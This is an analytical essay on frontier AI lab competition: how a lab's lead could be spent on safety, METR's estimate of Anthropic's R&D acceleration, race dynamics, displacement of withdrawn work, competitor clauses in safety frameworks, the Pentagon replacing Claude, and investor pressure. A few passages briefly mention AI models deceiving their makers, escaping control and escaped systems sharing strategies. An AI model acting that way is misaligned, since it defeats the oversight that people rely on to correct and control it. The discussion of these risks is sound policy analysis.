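When the rival crosses the threshold, the leader has made 15 months of progress and its advantage in capability is five times what it was, but its lead in time hasn't grown. If the leader stopped work, the rival would still catch up in three months, so the leader has only those three months to spend on safety. Some safety research might also go five times faster, but other tasks wouldn't, such as bringing in outside reviewers or watching how a model behaves over a month of real use.

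A six-week delay, the length Anthropic announced in November 2026, would use about half of that. If the leader stopped all capability research for six weeks after crossing the threshold, it would be only 7.5 months of old-pace progress ahead when its rival crossed. A six-week stop just before the threshold would leave it in the same position. But the later stop could improve safety more, because with AI's help the lab might do 7.5 months' worth of safety research in those six weeks instead of 1.5.

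The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late in takeoff for this reason, and because haste is more dangerous then. It also says weak security is a reason to slow down early, because the models competitors could steal would be less capable. Waiting also leaves the late safety research to AI systems whose trustworthiness is in doubt.

All this assumes that capability research stops, but Anthropic delayed only pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged smaller-scale research would continue and make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much lower estimate of the time lost. In the AI Futures Project's model, a six-week pretraining delay sets dangerous capabilities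 back by a median of only two or three days, though the team thinks this is slightly too low. If that is roughly right, the delay uses up very little of Anthropic's lead and barely postpones dangerous capabilities, so its value would lie in the security and alignment work done before the new model exists.

Lifland's model gives larger delays for another of Anthropic's measures. The company says it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. If it did so throughout takeoff, Lifland's model estimates that the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Because the wait applies to every new model, it slows a lab most when takeoff is fastest and new models come most often.

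A lead can also shrink if rivals get hold of the leader's work. Theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would shrink it the most. A rival that stole them on the day the leader crossed the threshold would immediately have the same research assistant and would be behind only in chips and know-how.

Imitation is slower. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a better model's outputs. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation lets Chinese labs close about half of the lead that the top American labs should get from having sixteen times as much computing power. If imitation also halved the three-month lead in the example, a six-week delay would use up the rest. Anthropic says its countermeasures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways round them.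 A lab can largely avoid distillation, though not theft, by keeping a model entirely in-house.

Staff who change employers take methods with them. If a departing researcher saved the rival a month of experiments, the three-month lead would fall to two. ChinaTalk adds that ideas leak at San Francisco house parties, and that training data sold at a premium to the leading labs is often much cheaper a few months later. A lab that guards its secrets badly therefore has less time for other precautions.

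The fivefold speed-up is far beyond what anyone has demonstrated. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what a fourfold gain in staff productivity would mean if it applied to all their work, including meetings and thinking, and calls such a gain very unlikely so far. Even with that gain, research overall would speed up less than fourfold, because experiments still take time and chips.

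### How long are the leads?

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one capability index. In 2026 it counted 17 changes at the top of the index from February 2024 through June 2026, and the median model stayed there for about seven weeks. It also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the frontier by about four months. Time at the top is only a rough guide to a lab's lead, because a model also loses the top spot when its own lab releases a better one.

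Amodei estimates in WPXI that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and lead Chinese labs by six to twelve months. This fits reasonably well with Epoch's figures, which put the Chinese lag at about seven months. ChinaTalk adds two months to that lag because Epoch dates models by public release, while OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months.

On these numbers, one American lab could go through takeoff alone only if takeoff lasted no more than a few months. American labs as a group could go through a takeoff of about six months before any Chinese lab started. A decisive lead is therefore more plausible for a country than for a company, and in that case the culture that mattered would be that of several American labs.

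However, public models don't always show which lab is ahead. Suppose that one lab releases every model immediately and another holds each model back for four months. If the second lab's public models are two months behind, its unreleased ones are two months ahead. Anthropic had a backlog of unreleased models in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three, code-named Model 2, which finished training in July, Model 3, in August or September, and Model 4, in September or October. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei has also said that the company probably gave up much of a "several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. A public ranking during those months would have missed that lead, but it would also have missed any unreleased model at OpenAI or Google, so Anthropic's own account can't establish how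 far ahead it was.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. Two months later METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, published an outside check on Anthropic's own pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

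METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. In the main measurement, growth on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowers the ratio to 1.4.

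Unreleased models mattered here too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's last published estimate was about 1.7 and that adding newer internal models raised it to 1.9. He writes that with only the public models, a sceptic could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Faster progress alone does not prove that AI is speeding up its own development. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

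Staff estimates are even less useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees said in informal polls on the company's Slack that the latest model made them up to twelve times as fast, and that METR treated their answers as very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, had concluded from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

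Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead. METR lists possible errors in both directions. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, while further automation could make the estimate too low. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next twelve months, but had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the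 review.

The review covers only one company, so it cannot show whether Anthropic's lead grew. If its rivals also doubled their pace, a three-month lead is still three months long but contains six months of progress at the old rate. If they did not speed up as much, Anthropic's lead is growing.

In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure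 was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In a fast takeoff, a lab's honesty about such a borderline reading could determine whether anyone outside learns in time that takeoff has begun.

### Racing to keep the lead

If a lead gives a lab time for safety work at the critical stage, even a careful lab has a reason to race now so that it has a lead to use later. A commenter, RogerDearnaley, makes a version of this argument in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and 60 per cent when a rival does, then the chance falls by 20 percentage points if Anthropic alone stops.

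The figures are guesses, and the comparison leaves out the option of spending the lead on safety while staying ahead. Suppose that each month the leader spends on safety at the critical stage adds 5 percentage points to its chance of success. If it knows its lead is three months, it should spend almost all of it on safety, which raises its chance to nearly 95 per cent. If it knows only that the lead is between one and five months, with every length equally likely, its best choice is to spend one month, for an 85 per cent chance. Spending two months would carry a one-in-four risk of losing first place and lower its overall chance to 82.5 per cent. The average lead is three months in both cases, but uncertainty about rivals' hidden models cuts the time the leader should spend on safety from almost three months to one.

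Racing for a longer lead may not produce one. If the rival speeds up in response, the gap stays at three months and both labs reach the dangerous stage sooner. A lab also may not need the lead to influence others. In a footnote, Amodei says that setting an example still works to some extent for a lab that isn't in front, and Mowshowitz uses this to argue that Anthropic could raise other labs' standards from second place.

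The argument that a lab can lead by example is good if takeoff is slow, because rivals then have years to copy it. If takeoff is fast, the leader would get through it before its example had spread. But a fast takeoff is also when the case for staying ahead is strongest, so a lab can't claim the full benefit of both its lead and its example.

The argument for racing also depends on who makes it. In June 2026 Anthropic said that a halt by one company would change who leads but achieve nothing broader, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*. But if the first lab's habits determine the outcome, it matters a great deal who leads, and Anthropic's reason for continuing is that it trusts itself more than its rivals. OpenAI or Google could reason the same way, and if each lab believes it is the careful one, all of them race.

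Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, rejects the conclusion for a different reason. He thinks the danger is already so great that a lab should stop even alone, and that one lab's stopping makes it easier for others to stop. A rough calculation shows how great the danger has to be. Suppose that a halt by every lab would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 per cent. If that chance is 80 per cent with the careful lab in front and 60 per cent with its rival in front, as RogerDearnaley has it, a lone halt is worthwhile only if the others are at least 57 per cent likely to stop as a result. If the chances were instead 30 and 25 per cent, about 7 per cent would be enough.

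## If a cautious lab holds back, do its rivals simply fill the gap?

A lab that stops alone may hope that others will follow. But if it is replaceable, rivals will take over the customers and projects it gave up. People have long defended other trades with the same argument. Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, defended arms exports in July 2002 by arguing that otherwise "someone else supplies the arms that we supply", according to Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will*.

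The argument against holding back is strongest when several labs have models of similar quality and computing power to spare, and customers can switch between them easily. If a cautious lab turns down a job under these conditions, a rival does it anyway. The cautious lab loses the revenue and any say in how the rival does the work. The job also tends to go to a company that accepts it because it worries less about the danger. By this argument, even someone who cares only about reducing harm, not about profit, should want the cautious lab to take the job.

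### The arithmetic of displacement

Whether that conclusion holds depends on how much of the work rivals take over and how badly they do it. Suppose a lab gives up x units of some activity, such as conversations in which its model gives medical advice, and each unit does harm a on average. Rivals take over a share d of the activity, the displacement rate, and do harm b per unit. The withdrawal removes xa of harm and adds xdb, so total harm changes by

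x(db − a).

The table works this out for a single unit, using invented values.

| Who withdraws | Own harm (a) | Rivals' harm (b) | Displacement rate (d) | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful lab | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| A careful lab that rivals can't easily replace | 1 | 3 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| A lab exactly as safe as its rivals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A careless lab | 3 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

In the top row, rivals take over only half of the careful lab's work, but harm still rises because they do three times as much damage per unit. In the bottom row, they take over all of it, but harm falls by two-thirds because they do a third as much damage per unit. Withdrawal raises harm whenever the displacement rate, d, is greater than a/b, the lab's harm per unit divided by its rivals'. If the rivals are three times as harmful, withdrawal raises harm once they take over more than a third of the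 work. If the lab is no safer than its rivals, withdrawal can't raise harm unless they take over more than it gave up. The replaceability argument is therefore a good reason not to withdraw only if the lab is more careful than its rivals.

Every lab has a motive to believe that it is safer than its rivals, and this can lead it to misjudge the effect of withdrawing. Suppose a lab's work causes one unit of harm, rivals would replace half of that work if the lab withdrew (d = 0.5), and their work is 1.2 times as harmful (b = 1.2). Withdrawing would then reduce total harm by 0.4 units. If the lab wrongly believes that its rivals' work is three times as harmful as its own (b = 3), it will calculate that withdrawing would increase total harm by 0.5 units.

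The displacement rate also depends on the period we consider. If no rival can do the work for three months and one can do all of it after that, d is zero for the first quarter and 0.75 for the first year. Three months could matter a great deal if the withheld model is good at breaking into computers and defenders use the time to patch them.

### Doing the same work more safely

Safety culture often leads a lab to run another test or fix a fault rather than withdraw a product. The lab then sells the same product to the same people, so rivals have no gap to fill. If output stays at x and harm per unit falls from a to a′, total harm falls by x(a − a′).

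Customers may leave if the extra care makes the product slower, more expensive or more irritating. Suppose a safeguard halves a lab's harm per unit from 1 to 0.5, while its rivals cause 3 per unit and pick up every customer who leaves. If one customer in ten leaves, harm falls by 0.45 among those who stay and rises by 0.2 among those who leave, a net fall of 0.25 per original unit. The safeguard would increase total harm only if more than a fifth of customers left.

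This calculation treats the people who leave as typical customers, and often they aren't. A filter that blocks requests for malicious software mostly drives away people who want malicious software. If those few users cause most of the harm and nearly all of them find another model, the filter prevents much less of it than the averages suggest.

### The weakest, the sum and the best

The formula adds up harm across labs, but some dangers don't combine this way. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares three ways individual contributions can combine into a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it. Under the ordinary summation rule, the community gets the total of all contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, it gets only the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets the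 largest, as when many people search for a cure and one success is enough.

Hirshleifer showed that people's tendency to contribute too little to a shared good is much milder when the smallest contribution determines the result (the weakest-link rule) than when contributions add up (summation), and worse when only the largest contribution counts (the best-shot rule). Someone who neglects a link in a chain weakens it for himself too, while someone who stops searching for a cure can hope that somebody else will find it.

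Misuse comes closest to the weakest-link rule, since a well-informed criminal will pick the model with the weakest safeguards. Suppose that four of five equally capable models stop 90 per cent of attempts at some crime and the fifth stops 40 per cent. If one of the careful labs improves to 99 per cent, the criminal's chance of success stays at 60 per cent, but if the careless lab improves to 90, it falls to 10 per cent. A single lab that doesn't care about the result can keep the minimum low, so Hirshleifer's finding that underprovision is milder under this rule gives little reassurance here.

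Real criminals are less well informed than the one in this example. A terrorist may not know which model has the weakest safeguards and may use a famous one instead, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. Switching can also be hard, especially from a company's online service to a model that users have to run themselves. And two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either alone. In all these cases, one lab's safeguards still prevent some misuse even when a rival's are weaker.

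Some accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad health advice or encouraging a suicidal person, grow with the number of users. They follow the summation rule, meaning that each lab's accidents add to the total. If a lab has a fifth of all users and starts out as accident-prone as the others, halving its rate of such answers cuts the total by a tenth, even if its rivals remain careless.

Safety research that anyone can use is close to a best-shot public good, one whose level depends on the largest single contribution. If one lab publishes a reliable way to detect a model that deceives its makers, every lab can use it, even if the others contribute nothing. Hirshleifer found that free-riding does the most harm to this kind of public good, so a lab whose culture makes it do the research regardless is especially valuable. But the research protects people only if other labs use it, and in Gan's model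 they offset part of the safety benefit by going faster.

If a lab loses control of its own system, everyone may suffer, however careful the other labs were. Any lab might be the one that fails, so the total risk depends on every lab, not just the least careful one. Adding the labs' risks together gives roughly the total when the risks are small and independent, as in the earlier example of five labs with a 2 per cent risk each, but overstates it when they are large. If the other labs together have a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a lab that eliminates its own 2 per cent risk lowers the total only from 51 to 50 per cent, half the reduction it would achieve if the others were safe.

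### Policies that allow labs to match a careless rival

Several companies have built into their own rules a version of the idea that rivals would fill the gap. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards follow. Thirteen organisations had one by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the frameworks refer, openly or by implication, to marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already cause.

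The wording varies a good deal:

- **Anthropic's** Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, which a third version has since replaced, covers the case where another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.
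- **OpenAI's** framework of April 2025 allows a similar adjustment if the company can rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It has to announce the change, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and stay "more protective than the other AI developer".
- **Google DeepMind's** framework of September 2025 allows lower security for a model that can do little more than public models with weaker security. An earlier version had made adoption of its protocols partly dependent on whether others adopted similar ones.
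- **Meta's** critical threshold applies only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model".
- **Microsoft** considers what a model adds to tools already available, including open-weight models.
- **Amazon** looks for help beyond "publicly available research or existing tools", a phrase that might include rival models.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy was much narrower. The company would consider loosening restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Anthropic added the broader clause in October 2024.

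These clauses have a reasonable purpose. A safeguard may be slow and expensive, and it may protect nobody if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. But Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can tell when this is true. It would need to know that the rival's model is as capable as it seems, and capability is hard to measure even in a company's own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model required them. A company would also need to know that the rival's safeguards are weaker, but rivals keep some of them secret. If it is wrong on either point, it could remove protections that were doing some good.

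Even with perfect information, the reasoning holds at best for misuse. Other harms can add up across companies. When a second company weakens its safeguards against bad health advice, more people receive bad advice. If one risky model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping control, a second model with the same chance roughly doubles the risk of an escape. Williams and colleagues add that escaped systems might exchange code or strategies.

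Williams and colleagues also worry that if many companies follow such a clause, one careless developer could set off a sudden general decline, or standards could slip in steps too small for anyone to notice. If four companies each make two changes, and each change raises total risk by 3 per cent, the eight changes together raise it by about 27 per cent. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless rival would limit how far it could weaken its own safeguards, but they could still end up very weak. They studied what the policies permit, not whether any company had used the permission.

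They also mention a legal risk. If a miner worked at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two was enough to cause his disease, each owner can truthfully say that he would have fallen ill even without exposure at that owner's mine. Some courts would still hold every owner liable.

### Glover's reply

The philosopher Jonathan Glover distinguished two such excuses in a 1975 essay, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). One is that an act makes too little difference to matter, and the other is that it makes no difference at all.

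To answer the claim that one person's act makes too little difference to matter, Glover describes a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people each have a plate of a hundred beans. Every bandit takes one bean from every plate. Each says he has harmed nobody, since nobody would miss one bean, but the villagers have lost their lunch. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each bandit's act counts as a fraction of the whole harm, not as zero. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of class notes on Glover's essay, includes a student's objection that in cases like the smog in Los Angeles, each person's fraction may be too small to show that anyone did wrong. That objection hardly excuses a frontier lab, because there are only a handful of them.

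Divisibility doesn't answer "if I don't do it, someone else will", because a replacement leaves the total harm the same. Glover's example is a scientist who can take a job developing chemical weapons and knows that an equally qualified colleague will take it otherwise. He thinks anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find this excuse very hard to answer. In his view, asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't work, because a full description of the act has to mention the waiting replacement, and that brings back the scientist's original excuse.

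Glover looks for a better reply in the side effects of taking or refusing the job. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful work. A refusal on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job and secretly plans to work slowly has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Some side effects also grow as others respond to them. Glover calls these spirals and compares them to a run on a currency, though he admits that nobody can say in advance where one begins.

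The formula x(db − a) leaves out these effects, so a withdrawal could do good even if the formula gives a net change of zero. Glover accepts that side effects can also count against refusing, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do better to accept. But a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could have a great effect, and a leading AI lab is more like Russell, because competitors, governments and possible recruits watch what it does. Its refusal can also have bad side effects that Glover's scientist needn't consider, such as giving a careless rival the revenue to train a larger model.

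Some people would refuse whatever the consequences. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's view that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover admires people who live this way but does not accept the principle, because they may avoid doing wrong themselves while others suffer as a result. By the same reasoning, a lab's refusal may show that its staff have good values without making anyone safer.

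### The Pentagon replaces Claude

In early 2026 the US Defense Department and Anthropic fell out over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's model. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that the department wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes" and that Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Legal accounts of the dispute mention only the first two uses, so the other two are one party's claim.

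The department did more than choose another supplier. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that this label had historically applied to foreign adversaries and that the decision threatened a contract worth up to $200 million. The formal designations followed in March under two laws.

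Rivals took over the work. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the military's classified AI work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Users of Maven, a military system from the software company Palantir, had moved months earlier. Michael said they liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok faster than both, though he had a clear interest in presenting the change as a success. Vincent names the replacement models but not the terms on which OpenAI and xAI supply them. The department's insistence on use for all lawful purposes suggests that both companies accepted that condition, but their contracts may contain other limits.

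A displacement rate of about 0.9 in a little over six months supports the sceptics less than it seems to, because most of what moved was presumably work that Anthropic had been willing to do. Anthropic had refused only two uses, but the department moved almost everything. At that rate, the change raised the harm from the ordinary work only if the new models do at least 11 per cent more harm per task than Claude did. Michael's comparison doesn't show whether they do, because it covered speed and what users liked.

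His figure also doesn't show whether ChatGPT or Grok has taken on either of the refused uses, so the displacement rate for them could be anything from zero to one. The weakest-link rule fits these uses best, since the department needs only one willing supplier. If the department wanted them at all, Anthropic's refusal could at most delay it until another company's model was ready. According to Freedom Bunker, the military still relied on Claude after the talks collapsed, including for operations in the Iran war, so replacing it took some time.

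The next refusal will probably cause a shorter delay, because a buyer that already has three suppliers can replace one in days. Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, and the department now uses several.

The refusal also had side effects of the kind Glover describes, and two court rulings have affected them in opposite ways. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. That makes it safer for other labs to say publicly what they will not do. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic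 does, not why", and that the department could reasonably fear further restrictions inside the model. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and on 10 November opponents were still urging the court to refuse, as Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026) reports.

The ruling bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is the company's own estimate, and its lawsuit gave it a reason to estimate high. But even a much smaller loss would give another lab's managers a reason to accept the department's terms, because refusing one or two uses could mean losing both the department and its contractors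 as customers.

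## Can a lab's safety priorities survive its investors and its need for revenue?

Anthropic could survive losing the Pentagon as a customer because it had other customers and plenty of investors. A lab short of money might have given in. Every frontier developer depends on money from people who may care less about safety than its founders do, and those people can influence how fast it develops AI.

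### How money puts pressure on a lab

Training and running frontier models costs more than a young company can earn. In 2025 Anthropic had nearly $4.6 billion in revenue and $12.65 billion in operating expenses, including $7.33 billion for computing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The company had to raise the difference from investors who could have backed a rival instead. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that it had raised $141.1 billion in total by the end of June 2026.

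Labs also have to order their computing capacity years ahead. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and including planned or cancellable contracts nearly doubles the total. One supplier is SpaceX's AI business, which makes the rival model Grok. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month, or about $4.3 billion for six weeks, once all the capacity is running. If a training run has to wait, Anthropic can use the chips to serve customers or for safety research in the meantime, but it owes the same payments under its firm contracts even if sales fall.

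Those sales depend on new models. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before the listing came from models less than six months old. If a lab released nothing for six months, many customers would keep using its older models until a rival offered something better, so it wouldn't lose 80 per cent of its revenue. But those customers might not stay long. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers without long contracts. Its quarterly growth fell from 145 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to about 45 per cent in the third, and Mowshowitz thinks one reason was that its models were weaker than OpenAI's Astra.

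If a delay lowers the share price, staff paid partly in shares lose money, and so do the executives who decide on the delay. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists Dario Amodei's stake at about 245 million shares, which were worth some $20 billion at the listing price. The founders have pledged to give 80 per cent of their equity to charity, which would leave him about $4 billion. The pledge weakens his personal motive to put the share price first, but he still has reason to want a high price because the charities would get more.

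In late 2026 Anthropic could still afford some delay. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its operations generated $6.6 billion in net cash in the first nine months of the year, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). A long slowdown would be much harder to afford, because the company has signed contracts on the assumption that it will keep growing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned investors that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default.

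### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must issue before it sells shares to the public. In it, the company warned that safety measures could slow its models. It had already put off a training run for more than a month to protect its models from theft, and said such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It also said its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense.

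An earlier draft said that safety work was "resource-intensive", had unclear returns, and competed with computing and expensive staff for limited funds. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the draft gave no figure for safety spending, but that Anthropic had said elsewhere that about 6 per cent of its research computing went to safety in a sample week in July.

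Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are not forecasts. They do make it harder for a shareholder to complain later that nobody mentioned delays. But Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also interprets it to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors. An investor could cite that passage to press the company to move faster.

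The warnings did not deter buyers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* reports that Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and raised about $81.3 billion. The shares began trading on 19 November and closed that day 17 per cent above the offer price. The sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, down from the $2 trillion investors had talked of in August. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had predicted that Anthropic's duty to the public might lead some investors to value it less. But Yeni Şafak attributes the fall to slower growth and collapsing prices for AI services, so the lower valuation is poor evidence that investors valued the company less because of its caution.

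### What the legal safeguards can stop

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires its directors to weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against a stated public purpose. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses the sale of Twitter to explain how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Elon Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth that the directors' duty to shareholders would have obliged them to sell, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the public too.

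Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that allows directors to be cautious but does not set how cautious they must be. Experts told La Nación that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, so the legal form can't explain any difference between the two companies.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, and they elect and can remove a majority of its directors, so investors can't take over the board by buying shares. But the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to elect directors willing to do so. Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust, which he thinks looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for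 AI safety.

On most other shareholder questions, the seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes through a single special share, however many ordinary shares the public buys. Amazon and Google hold shares that carry no ordinary votes. The special share protects the founders' priorities from investors, but it would also protect the founders from shareholders' objections if the founders came to care more about winning than about safety. The directors chosen by the trust would then be the main check on them.

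These devices don't oblige anyone to lend Anthropic money or buy its next issue of shares, and they don't protect it from its suppliers. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, provide much of its computing and resell its models, while also selling models of their own. Anthropic can't operate without its suppliers, so they can put pressure on it even without a vote.

### OpenAI's board crisis

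In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had more formal power than Anthropic's trustees have now. They controlled the company, had no duty to increase profits for shareholders and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. They did so, saying he had lost their confidence. Microsoft, the main investor, pressed for his return, as did venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable shares. Most of its roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Five days after the dismissal Altman was chief executive again, and two of the directors who had removed him resigned, as Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts.

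The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not run OpenAI without its researchers and Microsoft's money. Sceptics can fairly cite this as proof that formal control is weaker than it looks. It is weaker evidence that investors will overturn a safety decision, because the board did not give safety as its reason for dismissing him. Staff may have acted out of loyalty to Altman or anger at a decision the board had barely explained, as well as to protect the value of their shares.

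In October 2025, OpenAI announced that its business had become a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the business's shares and kept the power to appoint and remove its directors, so it can still replace directors who neglect safety. But it has no more power than the old board had to stop staff or investors from leaving, and its wealth now depends heavily on the value of the business.

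During OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he said it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, disagreed, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

Anthropic's employees now get votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. They could join the founders in outvoting the trust, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to influence a dispute. Anthropic's staff could help block a rash decision by the trustees or a necessary one, so the outcome depends largely on what they believe about risk.

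### What departing staff said

Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that the company had put products before safety and calling for a "cultural change". Altman did not dispute the criticism. Time reports that he replied, "We have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it." Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

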